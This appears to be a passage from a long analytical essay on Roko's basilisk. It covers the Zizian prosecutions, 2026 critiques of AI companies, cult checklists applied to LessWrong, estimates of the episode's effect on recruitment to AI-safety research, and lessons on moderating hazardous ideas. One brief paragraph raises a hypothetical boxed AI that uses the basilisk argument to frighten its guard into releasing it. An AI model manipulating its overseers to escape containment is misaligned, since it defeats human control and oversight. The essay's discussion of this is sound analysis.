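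The Department of Justice announced that the attorney general had directed prosecutors to seek the death penalty against Youngblut. In July 2026 her lawyers questioned whether officers had described the shooting accurately, Keays (2026) reported in *'Substantial concerns'* for the Vermont news site VTDigger. On 28 September the court held its first hearing in more than a year. The judge was worried about how slowly the prosecution was sharing its evidence and set another hearing for 23 November, according to Keays (2026) in *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*.

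LaSota, Zajko and a third defendant face gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland. LaSota also faces a separate federal charge of having guns while she was a fugitive, to which she has pleaded not guilty. None of the charges reported against her is for a killing. In March 2026 a judge agreed to have her competence to stand trial evaluated, after her lawyer reported that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to a crime ring.

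In 2026, one of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest pleaded no contest to misdemeanours, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. That person says they broke with the group before the first death, and nobody has linked them to the killings.

### Whether the basilisk harmed anyone in the group

LaSota's blog is good evidence that ideas like the basilisk can frighten someone badly. Other cases include the few distressed readers of December 2010 and the 13 people in the 2016 survey who had worried for at least a month. The evidence that such ideas led to violence is much weaker.

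The group did many other things that could unsettle a vulnerable person. Members believed that the two halves of the brain could have different genders and conflicting interests. They tried to keep one half awake while the other slept, and lost sleep as a result. Bauckholt and Youngblut reportedly cut off their friends. Some members lived on an old tugboat and later in trucks. A CFAR employee said that LaSota sought out people who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated", so some members may have been in trouble before they heard her ideas. Nobody can separate the effect of the basilisk from these other influences in a group of perhaps a dozen people.

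The alleged motives have nothing to do with future AIs, either. The dispute with Lind began over unpaid rent, and prosecutors say his killer wanted to stop him from testifying. The Vermont shooting happened at a traffic stop.

Decision theory may have mattered more than the basilisk. The Zizians reportedly thought timeless decision theory required them to resist blackmail and other wrongs absolutely. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to ignore all acausal blackmail, but ignoring an imaginary AI is harmless, while refusing to back down in front of a landlord or a police officer can get people killed. Refusal also works as a deterrent only if the other side can predict it, and a landlord cannot inspect his tenants' reasoning the way one program can inspect another's code. If members did reason this way, they applied a rule meant for such programs where its main justification fails. No court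 has examined whether they did.

### How far the case bears on AI risk researchers

The critics have a good argument based on recruitment. A movement that tells gifted young people that everyone's life may depend on them should expect to attract some who act on this in dangerous ways. In 2010 the Institute's appeal for visiting fellows asked for winners of mathematics competitions who would help to avert human extinction. Bauckholt had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and became interested in the rationalists after a CFAR event in 2019. The associate charged with killing Lind was a young data scientist. He dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he called himself a former follower.

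Defenders can answer that the community noticed the danger and tried to keep its distance. Salamon wanted to exclude LaSota from one of CFAR's programmes because of her strange beliefs and behaviour. A committee overruled her, but CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. After the 2019 protest, about three years before the first killing, a community member published an anonymous warning that called the group a cult and coined the name "Zizians". By then the group regarded MIRI and CFAR as enemies. Yudkowsky refused to read the data scientist's statement and said, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

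Both sides have a point about the numbers. Five people facing murder charges is a lot for a community of several thousand. But all five belonged to one small group and their cases are connected, so this is closer to one disaster than to five independent ones. The cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely the next AI researcher is to become violent.

In 2010 one critic of the ban had asked, to provoke a response, what would stop people who reasoned like Yudkowsky from killing. After 2025 critics of the movement could point to real deaths, though none of the reported charges involves killing to prevent extinction. The case is a serious warning about isolated groups with extreme ideas, and CFAR's committee should have listened to Salamon. It is very weak evidence about researchers who study AI safety in a laboratory and live ordinary lives outside it.

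### Defector and the articles of 2026

By 2026, writers were also using the basilisk against people inside the AI industry. West Coast Stat Views mocked the "True Believers" whom the basilisk had supposedly terrorized. The most developed example is *What If We Could Have A Future?*, which Albert Burneko wrote for Defector in September 2026 after two engineers at the AI company Anthropic posted warnings on Twitter. One wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. The other put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

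Burneko thought AI companies' warnings relied on the same trick as Roko's argument, though he did not accuse the companies of fearing the basilisk. In his account, Roko's argument treats the AI's arrival as settled and leaves people only the choice of how to get along with it, and the companies' warnings similarly move the discussion from whether to build the technology to how. He called this way of thinking "inherently regressive, fascist".

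Burneko's best evidence is that most people in the industry who talk about extinction keep building the AI they say might cause it, though one of the two engineers had resigned. Some of them would reply that others will build AI anyway, and that it is better to have careful people involved. That may be true, but it assumes that nobody can stop AI, which is the assumption Burneko objects to.

Burneko's account of the basilisk is much weaker. He wrote that the AI would punish people who had worked to prevent it or refused to take part, and that it would therefore be wise to help build it. But Roko wanted nobody to build it, which puts him on the same side as Burneko, who wants people to be able to refuse such a technology collectively. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI in *Time* magazine in 2023. The two people most closely associated with the basilisk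 are therefore poor examples of the view that AI is inevitable.

Burneko also dismissed the danger by comparing AI to autocorrect, a description that was badly out of date by September 2026. His political argument does not depend on the comparison, since people could reasonably demand the right to refuse a technology because it is powerful.

The AI's victims have gradually changed across these accounts. In 2010 the AI punished donors who gave less than everything, in 2018 it punished people who resisted it, and by 2026 it punished anyone who refused to help. Each successive version makes the argument look more like a company's sales pitch for AI. Burneko treated the basilisk as evidence about people worried about AI, but he relied on a version that Roko never proposed.

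### Testing the cult charge

Scholars of religion often avoid the word "cult" because people use it mainly for groups they dislike, and many prefer "new religious movement". Checklists for identifying cults do exist, however, and LessWrong users had applied two of them to their own community in August 2010, in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. One was by Eileen Barker, a sociologist of religion, and the other by the writer Shirley Harrison. The table lists Barker's six signs, with the answers of the user who thought LessWrong was probably a cult.

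| Barker's sign | The user's answer | What the basilisk episode adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group cuts itself off from society | Hardly, apart from some social separation | Nothing |
| Members rely on the group for their view of reality | Yes, many trusted Yudkowsky on arguments they could not follow | A little, since some users took his alarm as evidence of danger |
| Other people make members' important decisions | Yes, for example about signing up for cryonics | Nothing, as he controlled a website and not users' lives |
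| The group draws sharp lines between "us" and "them" that nobody may question | Yes, for example against religious belief | A little, since one topic was off limits, though it was not a line of this kind |
| Leaders claim divine authority | No | Nothing |
| The group pursues a single goal above all | "Obviously" | Some, since Roko wrote for donors who felt they ought to give everything |

Another user went through the same list and found that between two and four of the six signs applied, and that only the last applied strongly. This user pointed out that most people on the site had not signed up for cryonics, and that the forum respected the work of Robert Aumann, a religious mathematician. Neither list gives a threshold for how many signs make a group a cult, so the two users could agree on many of the facts and still reach opposite conclusions.

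Harrison's list has eight signs: a leader with a special mission, revealed doctrine, deceptive recruitment, alienation from family and friends, indoctrination, unpaid work that enriches the leader, misuse of funds, and a belief that everyone else is wrong. The first user thought the last sign applied very strongly and found traces of several others, such as volunteer work for an institute that paid Yudkowsky, but no deceptive recruitment or misuse of funds. The second user thought between two and six signs applied, none strongly.

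In the argument about money, the second user offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's pay was far above the average for researchers at similar nonprofits. Somebody found the tax filing for 2008, which showed that he had received $88,610, and compared this with the median income of $69,000 in the town where he lived. That wasn't the comparison the user had proposed, but the figures don't suggest that he was getting rich from his followers.

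The basilisk episode counts against the charge of deceptive recruitment. A leader who wanted to frighten his followers into giving money would have left Roko's post up, but Yudkowsky deleted it, insulted Roko and told people not to think about the idea. The episode gives slightly more support to the charge of alienation, because Roko had written that some donors' partners were threatening to leave them. But he presented this as a problem to solve, and nobody at the Institute was telling donors to give up their families.

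The critics' comparison with a cult is strongest on control of communication, a sign that neither list includes. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied "thought reform" in Communist China, put it first among his own criteria in 1961. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk for five years, and the software hid deletions from the people whose comments were removed. He also said he had objections to the argument but could not safely reveal them, so users had to take his word.

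The ban was still a very limited form of control. Unlike the prisoners Lifton wrote about, users could leave the site. They also attacked the ban on the site itself, sometimes in hundreds of comments, and could read the banned post on RationalWiki.

The Zizians fit Barker's list much better, if the reports about them are accurate. They lived apart from other people, some of them cut off their friends, and they considered eating meat gravely wrong for everyone, without exception. But they deny having a leader, and most definitions of a cult require one.

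## Did the episode change what scientists thought of AI risk?

Most scientists who heard of the basilisk never checked LessWrong against a list of warning signs. If the story turned any of them away from AI risk research, they probably formed a low opinion of the subject in passing and went on with other work. Nobody records who decides against joining a field, so these losses are hard to count.

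### What it takes to lose a recruit

The basilisk drove a scientist away from the field only if that scientist heard the story, connected it with AI risk rather than remembering it only as a joke about Grimes, and thought less of the subject because of it. It must also be true that the scientist would otherwise have joined the field, by doing research or supporting it in public. This last condition rules out most people. If a chemist laughed at LessWrong in 2014, that was bad for the forum's image, but the field didn't lose a recruit if the chemist was never going to take an interest in AI.

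Suppose there are 20,000 AI researchers, and 10% of them have heard of the basilisk and connect it with AI risk. That is 2,000 people. If 5% of those think less of the subject as a result, 100 people are left, and if 2% of the 100 would otherwise have joined, the field has lost two recruits:

20,000 × 10% × 5% × 2% = 2

All of these numbers are invented. Even two people out of 20,000 could have mattered, because the Singularity Institute had only four full-time employees in early 2011, and two more would have increased its staff by half. One person can also contribute far more than the average. Paul Christiano left quantum computing for AI risk research and founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began as one of the centre's projects, according to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Losing him would have seriously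 hurt the field, whereas many of the people who might have joined would have made little difference.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs, which are invented here too:

| | Researchers | Heard of it and connected it with AI risk | Thought less of the subject | Would have joined | Recruits lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 20,000 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 2 |
| Few people know the story | 20,000 | 2% | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |
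| Many know it and dislike what they hear | 20,000 | 30% | 20% | 5% | 60 |
| Only computer scientists who already read LessWrong | 500 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 4 |

None of the first three rows is absurd, yet the highest answer is 300 times the lowest. The last row has a fortieth as many people as the starting example but twice the loss, because the readers most likely to hear about the ban were also the most likely to join. Any damage in 2010 was probably concentrated among a few hundred people who already knew the forum, including the commenter who wondered that August whether to keep posting there.

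### How many scientists had heard of it

At first, hardly any scientists had heard of the episode. In August 2010 one LessWrong user doubted that anyone but regular readers of the forum at that month's Singularity Summit knew that Yudkowsky had deleted a post. This was a guess, but a sensible one, since the press had not yet covered the story.

The story of the basilisk later became easier to find. A commenter in the 2022 LessWrong thread *Where can I read about the Roko's basilisk drama* recalled that everyone who searched Google for LessWrong came across the basilisk because of RationalWiki. If so, a scientist who looked up the site would have met the story early, perhaps before reading anything about AI.

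Not everyone had heard of the basilisk, even among people who read LessWrong or the blogs around it. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* covers 3,083 respondents, 2,077 of whom answered a question about whether they knew what the basilisk was. About 73% did, 8% had only heard of it, and 19% had never heard of it, although the story had been circulating for almost six years. If a fifth of these readers had missed it, far fewer than 10% of all AI researchers may have known it in 2016.

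More people heard of the basilisk after Musk and Grimes went to the Met Gala in 2018. But people who know it as the pun that brought the couple together may not connect it with AI risk researchers.

### Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2012

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, started interviewing AI researchers and other experts by email in 2011, while the ban was in force. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists his six questions, none of which was about the basilisk. He asked when AI would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, how quickly it might then improve itself, and how likely it was to cause human extinction.

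His invitation did say that he was conducting the interviews for "a community blog: lesswrong.com", so recipients could look the site up. Several eminent people answered, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers. But any researchers who ignored the email because they thought badly of the site would not appear in the results.

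Kruel interviewed 37 people in all, and most of them seem to have found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1% and Tim Finin at 0.1%. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer, at the other extreme, was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

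None of the answers that AI Impacts quotes mentions the basilisk or LessWrong. William Uther does mention *Terminator*, and thought machines of that sort running amok was not a very likely scenario. Hollywood had already given researchers an embarrassing picture of AI risk with that film in 1984, before Roko's post.

Doubts about how soon AI would arrive don't explain much of this scepticism either. Twenty respondents gave complete estimates for human-level AI, and their median answers were a 10% chance by 2025, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2070. Many of the people who thought extinction implausible therefore probably expected very capable AI within their own careers. However, the respondents were an unusual group. Ten of the 27 whose predictions were detailed enough to classify specialised in general AI, which people tend to choose because they think it can succeed.

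Kruel's interviews may have put some researchers off. A commenter on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, one of the posts in his series, warned that his questions seemed loaded and would make him look uninformed. The commenter feared that undecided researchers would become less willing to listen to serious arguments about AI risk. If the commenter was right, a well-meant email could do the same damage as the basilisk, and Kruel's emails went directly to researchers the field wanted to attract.

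### Gates's interviews, 2022

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations.

Kruel's invitation named LessWrong, but Gates's offered money for a conversation about the benefits and risks of AI and did not mention AI safety. A researcher who despised the subject had no particular reason to decline, so this sample is much better for finding people who had been put off. But Gates recalled in *Re: "Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers"* that fewer than 5% of the researchers usually replied. At that rate, getting 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thought the people who accepted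 were unusually friendly and sociable, or wanted the money.

Gates's main questions did not mention the basilisk either, so the interviews give only indirect evidence. The first piece of evidence is the interviewees' median age, which was about 30, judging by when they finished their first degrees. A typical interviewee was therefore around 18 when Roko posted. Most could not have been recruited in 2010 and would have heard the story later, if at all.

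About 76% of these researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the narrower problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. People cannot avoid a field because of its reputation if they don't know it exists. They might still have had a general impression that people who worry about AI are strange, and some may have got it from the basilisk, but ignorance is a simpler explanation for why the majority who hadn't heard of alignment didn't work on it.

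Interviewees who had heard of alignment were slightly more likely than the others to accept the basic argument for it, that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended and that this is dangerous. Among those who answered a question about their interest in alignment work, 36% of the people who had heard of it were interested or already doing it, compared with 27% of the others. One would expect the opposite if the field's reputation had been driving most people away. These figures cannot show that the reputation did no harm, since people who like a subject are more likely to remember its name, and the difference is small for a sample of this size.

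At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 said the alignment argument was valid. Those who disagreed mostly gave reasons to do with AI. They expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, or to catch mistakes by testing systems before release. Some thought perfect alignment was unnecessary, or pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Those who thought AI with such general abilities would never exist most often said they could not see current methods producing it.

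Gates also asked 55 people, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. People who were not interested usually said they had other priorities and skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or did not feel close enough to the forefront of research. Gates tended to skip this question with people who had already rejected the arguments, so the actual share of interested people was probably lower.

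None of these common reasons is "those people seem like a cult", but that would be awkward for researchers to say to an interviewer who is paying them and plainly takes the subject seriously. Their answers are good evidence that they had intellectual objections, but weaker evidence that they had no social ones.

When Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51% reported that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that it had led them to do something new at work. Interviewees who liked the interviewer may have exaggerated these effects. But even if the real figures were half as high, these researchers' opinions were easy to change, and one friendly conversation with somebody who knew the arguments might have undone a bad first impression from years earlier.

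### Scott Aaronson's change of mind

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and an expert in quantum computing, has written the fullest account by a scientist of avoiding the rationalists and later joining them. He had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 and shared many of the community's interests, so he was the sort of person whose opinion of AI risk research the basilisk episode could have damaged.

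Aaronson gave a first version of the story in *Book Review* in October 2019. He wrote that he had been "repelled" by the rationalists' "cultier aspects" and had once thought of renaming his blog "More Wrong" to make fun of them. But he also had a reason unrelated to the community. He considered AI a distraction from climate change, which he expected to be so severe that survivors would be lucky to have stone tools.

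Aaronson had since moved closer to the AI risk community for four reasons. Deep learning had made astonishing progress. People who studied AI risk had begun to publish papers he found interesting, around the time his former student Christiano joined them. He admired the blogger Scott Alexander, whose constant doubts made him "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history". And when feminist bloggers attacked Aaronson in 2014 over a comment about his youth, he learned which people would support him. A reader objected that the last two were reasons to join a social club, not an intellectual movement.

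The reader had a point. If kindness and good writing can bring a scientist closer to a community before he accepts its main belief, embarrassment can also keep him away when he half accepts it. In 2019, Aaronson still did not know whether dangerous AI was worth worrying about, even over the next 500 years.

By June 2025 Aaronson was spending part of his time on AI alignment and called himself a rationalist. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, he explained why he hadn't adopted the label sooner. He had considered the rationalists' interest in AI a bizarre obsession until events made him drop that objection. He was a married professor with two children, while many of them were in their twenties and lived in group houses. He also thought they gave off "some (not all) of the vibes of a cult", with Yudkowsky as a guru who wrote in parables and taught that a select few carried the fate of the world.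 The deepest reason, he wrote, was fear that his academic colleagues and strangers on the internet would sneer at him.

Neither post mentions the basilisk. Yudkowsky's style and sense of mission made Aaronson think of a cult, and he could have observed both for years before Roko posted anything. One indirect connection is that Aaronson named RationalWiki among the mockers who had once seemed to threaten the community, and RationalWiki did more than any other site to spread the story. The basilisk may have added to the ridicule he feared, but it was one of many things that people ridiculed.

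The calculation counts only people who never joined the field, so it misses delays like Aaronson's. He joined more than a decade late, which could have harmed the field if the early years mattered most.

### What else kept scientists away

Academics who work on AI safety have described a reputation much like the one that worried Aaronson. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

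Krueger also complained in a LessWrong post that the forum had endorsed claims that rely on unstated assumptions, which led machine learning experts to conclude that its users were very confident and knew very little. His examples were the claims that AIs will be "rational agents" and that AIs might base their decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do.

The second example is the closest any of these academics came to the basilisk. Roko's AI and its victims are supposed to influence each other in this way, by imagining each other's reasoning. But Krueger objected to the general idea, not to Roko's use of it or to the ban. If Roko had never posted, LessWrong would still have been full of discussion of acausal trade, and a sceptical professor could have found it there. Some researchers, though, may know about acausal reasoning only because the basilisk made it famous, and for them the effects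 of the two cannot be separated.

The field also published little in the form scientists were used to, so anyone who judged it by its papers had few to read. Researchers outside universities told Krueger that they did not publish at machine learning conferences because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. In 2011 Karnofsky complained that the Institute had published few papers, and Aaronson listed the arrival of good papers among the things that changed his mind.

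Writing a paper on alignment did not always make outsiders feel welcome. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety academic, wrote on Twitter about an economist who had written an early alignment paper and posted about it on LessWrong. The paper showed what would follow from certain assumptions. By Hadfield-Menell's account, readers attacked the assumptions and ignored the reasoning, and as far as he knew, the economist never worked on alignment again.

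If the story is accurate, AI risk research did lose a potential recruit, but not because of the basilisk. Hadfield-Menell would not identify the economist, so nobody can check it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that it had happened as described. He thought the forum was better than most places at distinguishing "if X, then Y" from "X is true".

Hadfield-Menell's own experience is easier to check. He had helped develop a framework in which a machine is unsure what a person wants and has to learn it by interacting with them. He meant it as a precise way to describe a class of problems, and felt that people from LessWrong attacked it as a failed solution to all of alignment. Habryka replied that the forum had more than 100 posts on the framework, and that Hadfield-Menell's co-author Stuart Russell had promoted it as a solution. Both accounts may be right, because the people who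 run a forum can see many critical posts as a sign of interest while the person whose work is criticised can easily experience them as hostility.

The basilisk also did not stop Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, from working on AI risk. According to the notes of his conversation with GiveWell (2014) about AI risk and attitudes among AI researchers, a company or researcher could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in AI. That prospect gives people a strong motive to find reasons not to worry, whatever they think of LessWrong. Two years later, Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to study how to keep AI compatible with human interests.

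Some respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey wrote in what they thought had been wrong with the forum's ideas at its peak. The most common answers were narrow scholarship, with 20 mentions, and arrogance, with 16, while ten people complained of a personality cult. At least two brought up the basilisk. One found it silly and "mildly off-putting" but thought the site too useful to give up. Another complained that people had fixated on how ridiculous it was and so had never considered more plausible ideas about acausal trade. The basilisk may therefore have done more harm to research on decision theory, where it is a badly argued example of a real topic, than to research on AI risk as a whole.

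The strongest alternative to all of these explanations is that AI itself had progressed and could now do things most scientists had thought were decades away. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs people new to alignment with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it became almost as hard to get into as Harvard. This happened while RationalWiki's article on the basilisk was still online and the press had more material than ever for the cult charge.

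Something similar applies to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on deep learning. He left Google in 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI, and has put his own impression of the existential threat above 50%. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD raised Hinton's concern with Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, as an objection to treating AI risk as a religion. The objection is a good one, because Hinton did not get his views from LessWrong. But since he and Russell both took up AI risk, we can tell from their examples only that the story did not deter everyone, and can't estimate how many more scientists would have joined them without it.

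### The people whom strange ideas attracted

In the starting example, 2,000 researchers have heard of the basilisk and the field loses two of them. If just 0.1% of the 2,000 joined out of curiosity, the field would gain as many researchers as it lost. So it isn't obvious that the episode reduced recruitment.

A little evidence suggests that the episode brought people in. The commenter who blamed RationalWiki also noted in *Where can I read about the Roko's basilisk drama* that about once a year somebody turned up on LessWrong asking what the basilisk was. The story clearly attracted attention, but nobody knows whether any of these visitors stayed. When respondents to the 2016 survey reported how they had found LessWrong, the basilisk was not among the listed answers, and only 9% chose "other".

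The survey's donation figures are inconclusive, since people who take the basilisk seriously probably worry about AI anyway. The analyst was not convinced that the Institute had gained more from the story than it lost in donations and reputation, though the survey could not measure the losses.

In a passage that West Coast Stat Views reproduces, Carl Brown argued that people who hear the story come away with the idea of an impossibly powerful AI, even if somebody tells them not to take it seriously, and that this affects how they think about AI afterwards, which he regards as harmful. If he is right, the basilisk made some people take superintelligence more seriously, but he gave no evidence of how often this happens.

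There is much better evidence that strange ideas in general drew people in. Over a quarter of the 2016 respondents, 542 people, had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction in which Harry is a scientist. That was far more than came through any other source. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit his essays and this story with their decision to join the field. The manner that reminded Aaronson of a guru therefore also persuaded people to change careers. Still, a conventional computer scientist might well have found a Harry Potter novel by the founder of a research institute as embarrassing as the basilisk.

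Yudkowsky accepted this trade-off deliberately. In August 2010 he wrote that he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than many mediocre ones who thought the ideas were cool and did nothing. This was reasonable for an institute that could pay only a handful of people. It became less reasonable when the field needed university posts, government funding and reviewers for its papers, because these often depend on people who have been put off.

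Gates took the opposite view. After an interview, Gates rarely sent researchers to LessWrong, and only those who had already reacted well to the subject. The people running recruitment were still arguing about whether newcomers should be people who enjoy the forum. Gates wanted a broader group, including people who preferred to work in universities or companies, and expected those who would like the rationalists to find them through Google anyway.

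The results of one test fit Gates's approach. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports how machine learning researchers rated several introductions to AI safety. They most liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, and tended to dislike pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy. The writers' professions may not explain the ratings, since the pieces also differed in length, style and argument. But a field that relies on writers from its own circle will tend to attract readers who are already comfortable in that circle.

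Some researchers managed to work on AI alignment within academia. David Krueger had seven PhD students when he gave the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination* as an assistant professor at Cambridge. Some of the harshest critics of LessWrong's reputation among scientists took up alignment anyway.

### How to measure the effect

An easy first step would be to search the transcripts that 83 of Gates's interviewees agreed to share for "basilisk", "LessWrong" and "cult". Frequent mentions would be informative, because Gates's main questions did not invite them. Finding none would tell us less, because interviewees might have kept such thoughts to themselves.

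An experiment could show whether the story changes opinions. Researchers who had never heard of the basilisk would all read the same short introduction to AI risk, and a random half would also read an accurate account of Roko's post and the ban. Everyone would then rate how much the subject deserves scientists' attention and get a real offer, such as a place at a workshop, to see whether they accept. Another group could read about a founder who lost his temper over something ordinary. If that story hurt opinions of the field as much as the basilisk story did, the cause would be the bad behaviour rather than the strange idea.

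If half of those who read only the introduction think the subject deserves attention, the experiment would need about 385 people in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. At the 5% reply rate in Gates's study, that would require about 15,400 invitations, which is expensive but possible.

Measuring what people do is much harder. If 10% would normally accept the workshop place and the story reduced this to 8%, each group would need about 3,200 people, and the organisers would have to invite nearly 130,000. The loss in the starting example, two people out of 2,000, would be far too small to detect. Researchers also cannot simply pick out likely recruits in advance and study only them. Gates (2022) looked for characteristics that predict whether a conversation will have a lasting effect in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, but found the analysis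 too messy for the working to be worth publishing.

An experiment run now could not recreate the conditions of 2010, when scientists had little besides one forum and its founder by which to judge AI risk research. Comparing recruitment before and after the Slate article of July 2014 would not isolate the article's effect either, because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that same summer. Tom Chivers, in the book that Aaronson reviewed, credits *Superintelligence* with making AI risk a mainstream concern.

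The best people to ask about the early years are scientists who had some contact with the Institute but never endorsed its mission, such as some of the speakers at the Singularity Summit. An interviewer could ask why they didn't endorse it, and mention the basilisk only at the end to avoid suggesting the answer. They would be recalling decisions from about fifteen years ago, though, and might blame a story they heard much later. Emails they wrote at the time would be more reliable, if they kept them and were willing to share them.

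## How the community changed its handling of speculative and hazardous ideas

Nobody has run experiments to measure how much the basilisk hurt recruitment, but people drew lessons from it anyway. Their advice conflicts because they disagreed about what Yudkowsky had done wrong.

### What Yudkowsky should have done instead

In 2014 Yudkowsky called his outburst foolish but defended the rule behind the deletion, which is that nobody should post an idea that might harm its readers and cannot help them. Under this rule, a moderator can remove an idea without first finding out whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky compared posting such ideas to spraying the deadly image on walls in Langford's story, where the heroes try to clean it off. RationalWiki reports that he also called removing the post "a huge mistake", which is hard to reconcile with his defense of the rule unless he meant only that the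 removal had backfired.

He thought experts should be stricter still and never discuss a possible information hazard in public, even to explain why it is harmless, because someone might use the explanation to make it dangerous. He broke this rule in the same comment by explaining, with admitted reluctance, why the basilisk fails.

The rule overlooks the harm that deletion can do. Deleting a post makes people curious about it, and banning the subject stops them from correcting each other's mistakes. Yudkowsky reasoned that Roko's post had no benefits, so even a tiny chance of harm justified removing it. But a moderator has to weigh the drawbacks of deletion against the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability, so the probability matters.

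In the comments under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger pointed out that people can discuss a risky idea privately first, rather than publish every such idea or ban whoever publishes one. He also thought that keeping the ban after the argument had failed was a poor way to teach anyone to take real hazards seriously.

Answering misreadings early would have broken Yudkowsky's rule against discussing the basilisk, but he could have corrected the worst ones without explaining how the threat was supposed to work. His deletion notice could have said that Roko's post was wrong, as he did say that December, and that Roko wanted nobody to build such an AI. Journalists would then have had much less excuse for reporting the opposite of both points.

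Some readers wanted more discussion of the idea. One commenter under Bensinger's post thought that would-be censors should work on a defence against it instead. Another thought that a boxed AI like the one Stuart Armstrong had imagined might use the argument on its guard, and that a guard who had never heard it might panic and let the AI out.

LessWrong's wiki page on the basilisk, published with Bensinger's post, advised people with a serious information hazard to be careful about visibly suppressing it. It quoted Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards: "In many cases, the best response is no response." Bostrom meant that people should often carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because information is often valuable enough to be worth some risk. The wiki page was instead warning that censorship attracts attention. Yudkowsky could have accepted Bostrom's reason and still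 deleted Roko's post, because he saw no value in the post. Doing nothing would still probably have worked better, since commenters were already rejecting the argument and people soon forget most forum threads.

The wiki page also suggested keeping strange ideas away from newcomers. It took the idea of "weirdness points" from Peter Hurford, a writer on effective altruism, who argued that an audience will tolerate only so many odd opinions from one person. In 2010, AI risk already seemed odd without acausal trade. On the other side, the page cited the blogger Ozy Frantz, who warned that if you build a conventional audience and then reveal your one strange belief, your readers will think you have suddenly gone mad. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thought the right amount of strangeness depended on whom a group wanted to attract.

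In December 2015 one reader asked why this passage was there, and whether it meant that nobody should use the basilisk to start a conversation about AI risk. That would be sensible advice, but it conflicts with answering misreadings early, because a correction has to describe the forum's most embarrassing idea. A separate page for people who search for the story, like the wiki's, is a reasonable compromise.

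### How often suppression fails

Visibly trying to hide something tends to draw attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a photographer in 2003 over an aerial picture of her house. Hardly anyone had looked at the picture before the lawsuit, and hundreds of thousands did afterwards. The ban on the basilisk is now a standard example, but according to the wiki page, it was an isolated and unusual incident that might not support strong conclusions.

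A commenter called Houshalter explained the problem under Bensinger's post: "if censorship works, you will never hear about it." Perhaps it works 99% of the time. Suppose this is true, and that you hear about 90% of the failures but only one success in a thousand. The share of failures among the cases you hear about is

(1% × 90%) / (1% × 90% + 99% × 0.1%) ≈ 90%

A method that almost always works would therefore seem to fail nine times out of ten. These numbers are invented, but the distortion is large whenever failures are much easier to notice than successes. The basilisk shows that suppression can go badly wrong, but it is very little evidence of how often it does.

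Houshalter's evidence came from Reddit, where moderators can hide a comment from everyone except its author, as LessWrong's moderators did. On Reddit's technology forum, a program removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Houshalter said most users never notice silent removals, while visible ones bring moderators many angry messages.

Another user doubted that active, reasonably smart people would fail to notice that their posts were hidden, since a sudden lack of replies is suspicious and anyone can check from a second account. Someone cited a Reddit user who had posted for three years without realising that the site was hiding the posts. The sceptic replied that some women don't know they are pregnant until they give birth, and that such cases are little guide to what usually happens. The Tesla filter has a similar weakness as evidence, since people know about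 it only because someone eventually found it.

In 2010, LessWrong's moderators caused an uproar by deleting Roko's post, and another when users noticed that comments had been quietly removed. The basilisk was probably harder to suppress than most information, because the forum's users were technically skilled and suspicious, and anyone who had read the post could repeat its main idea in a paragraph. By contrast, one commenter observed that experts don't exactly hide information about nerve gas or deadly viruses, but they put it on page 425 of the third volume, in language you can follow only if you have read the rest, which is also a form of suppression but one that nobody complains about.

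### LessWrong's moderation now

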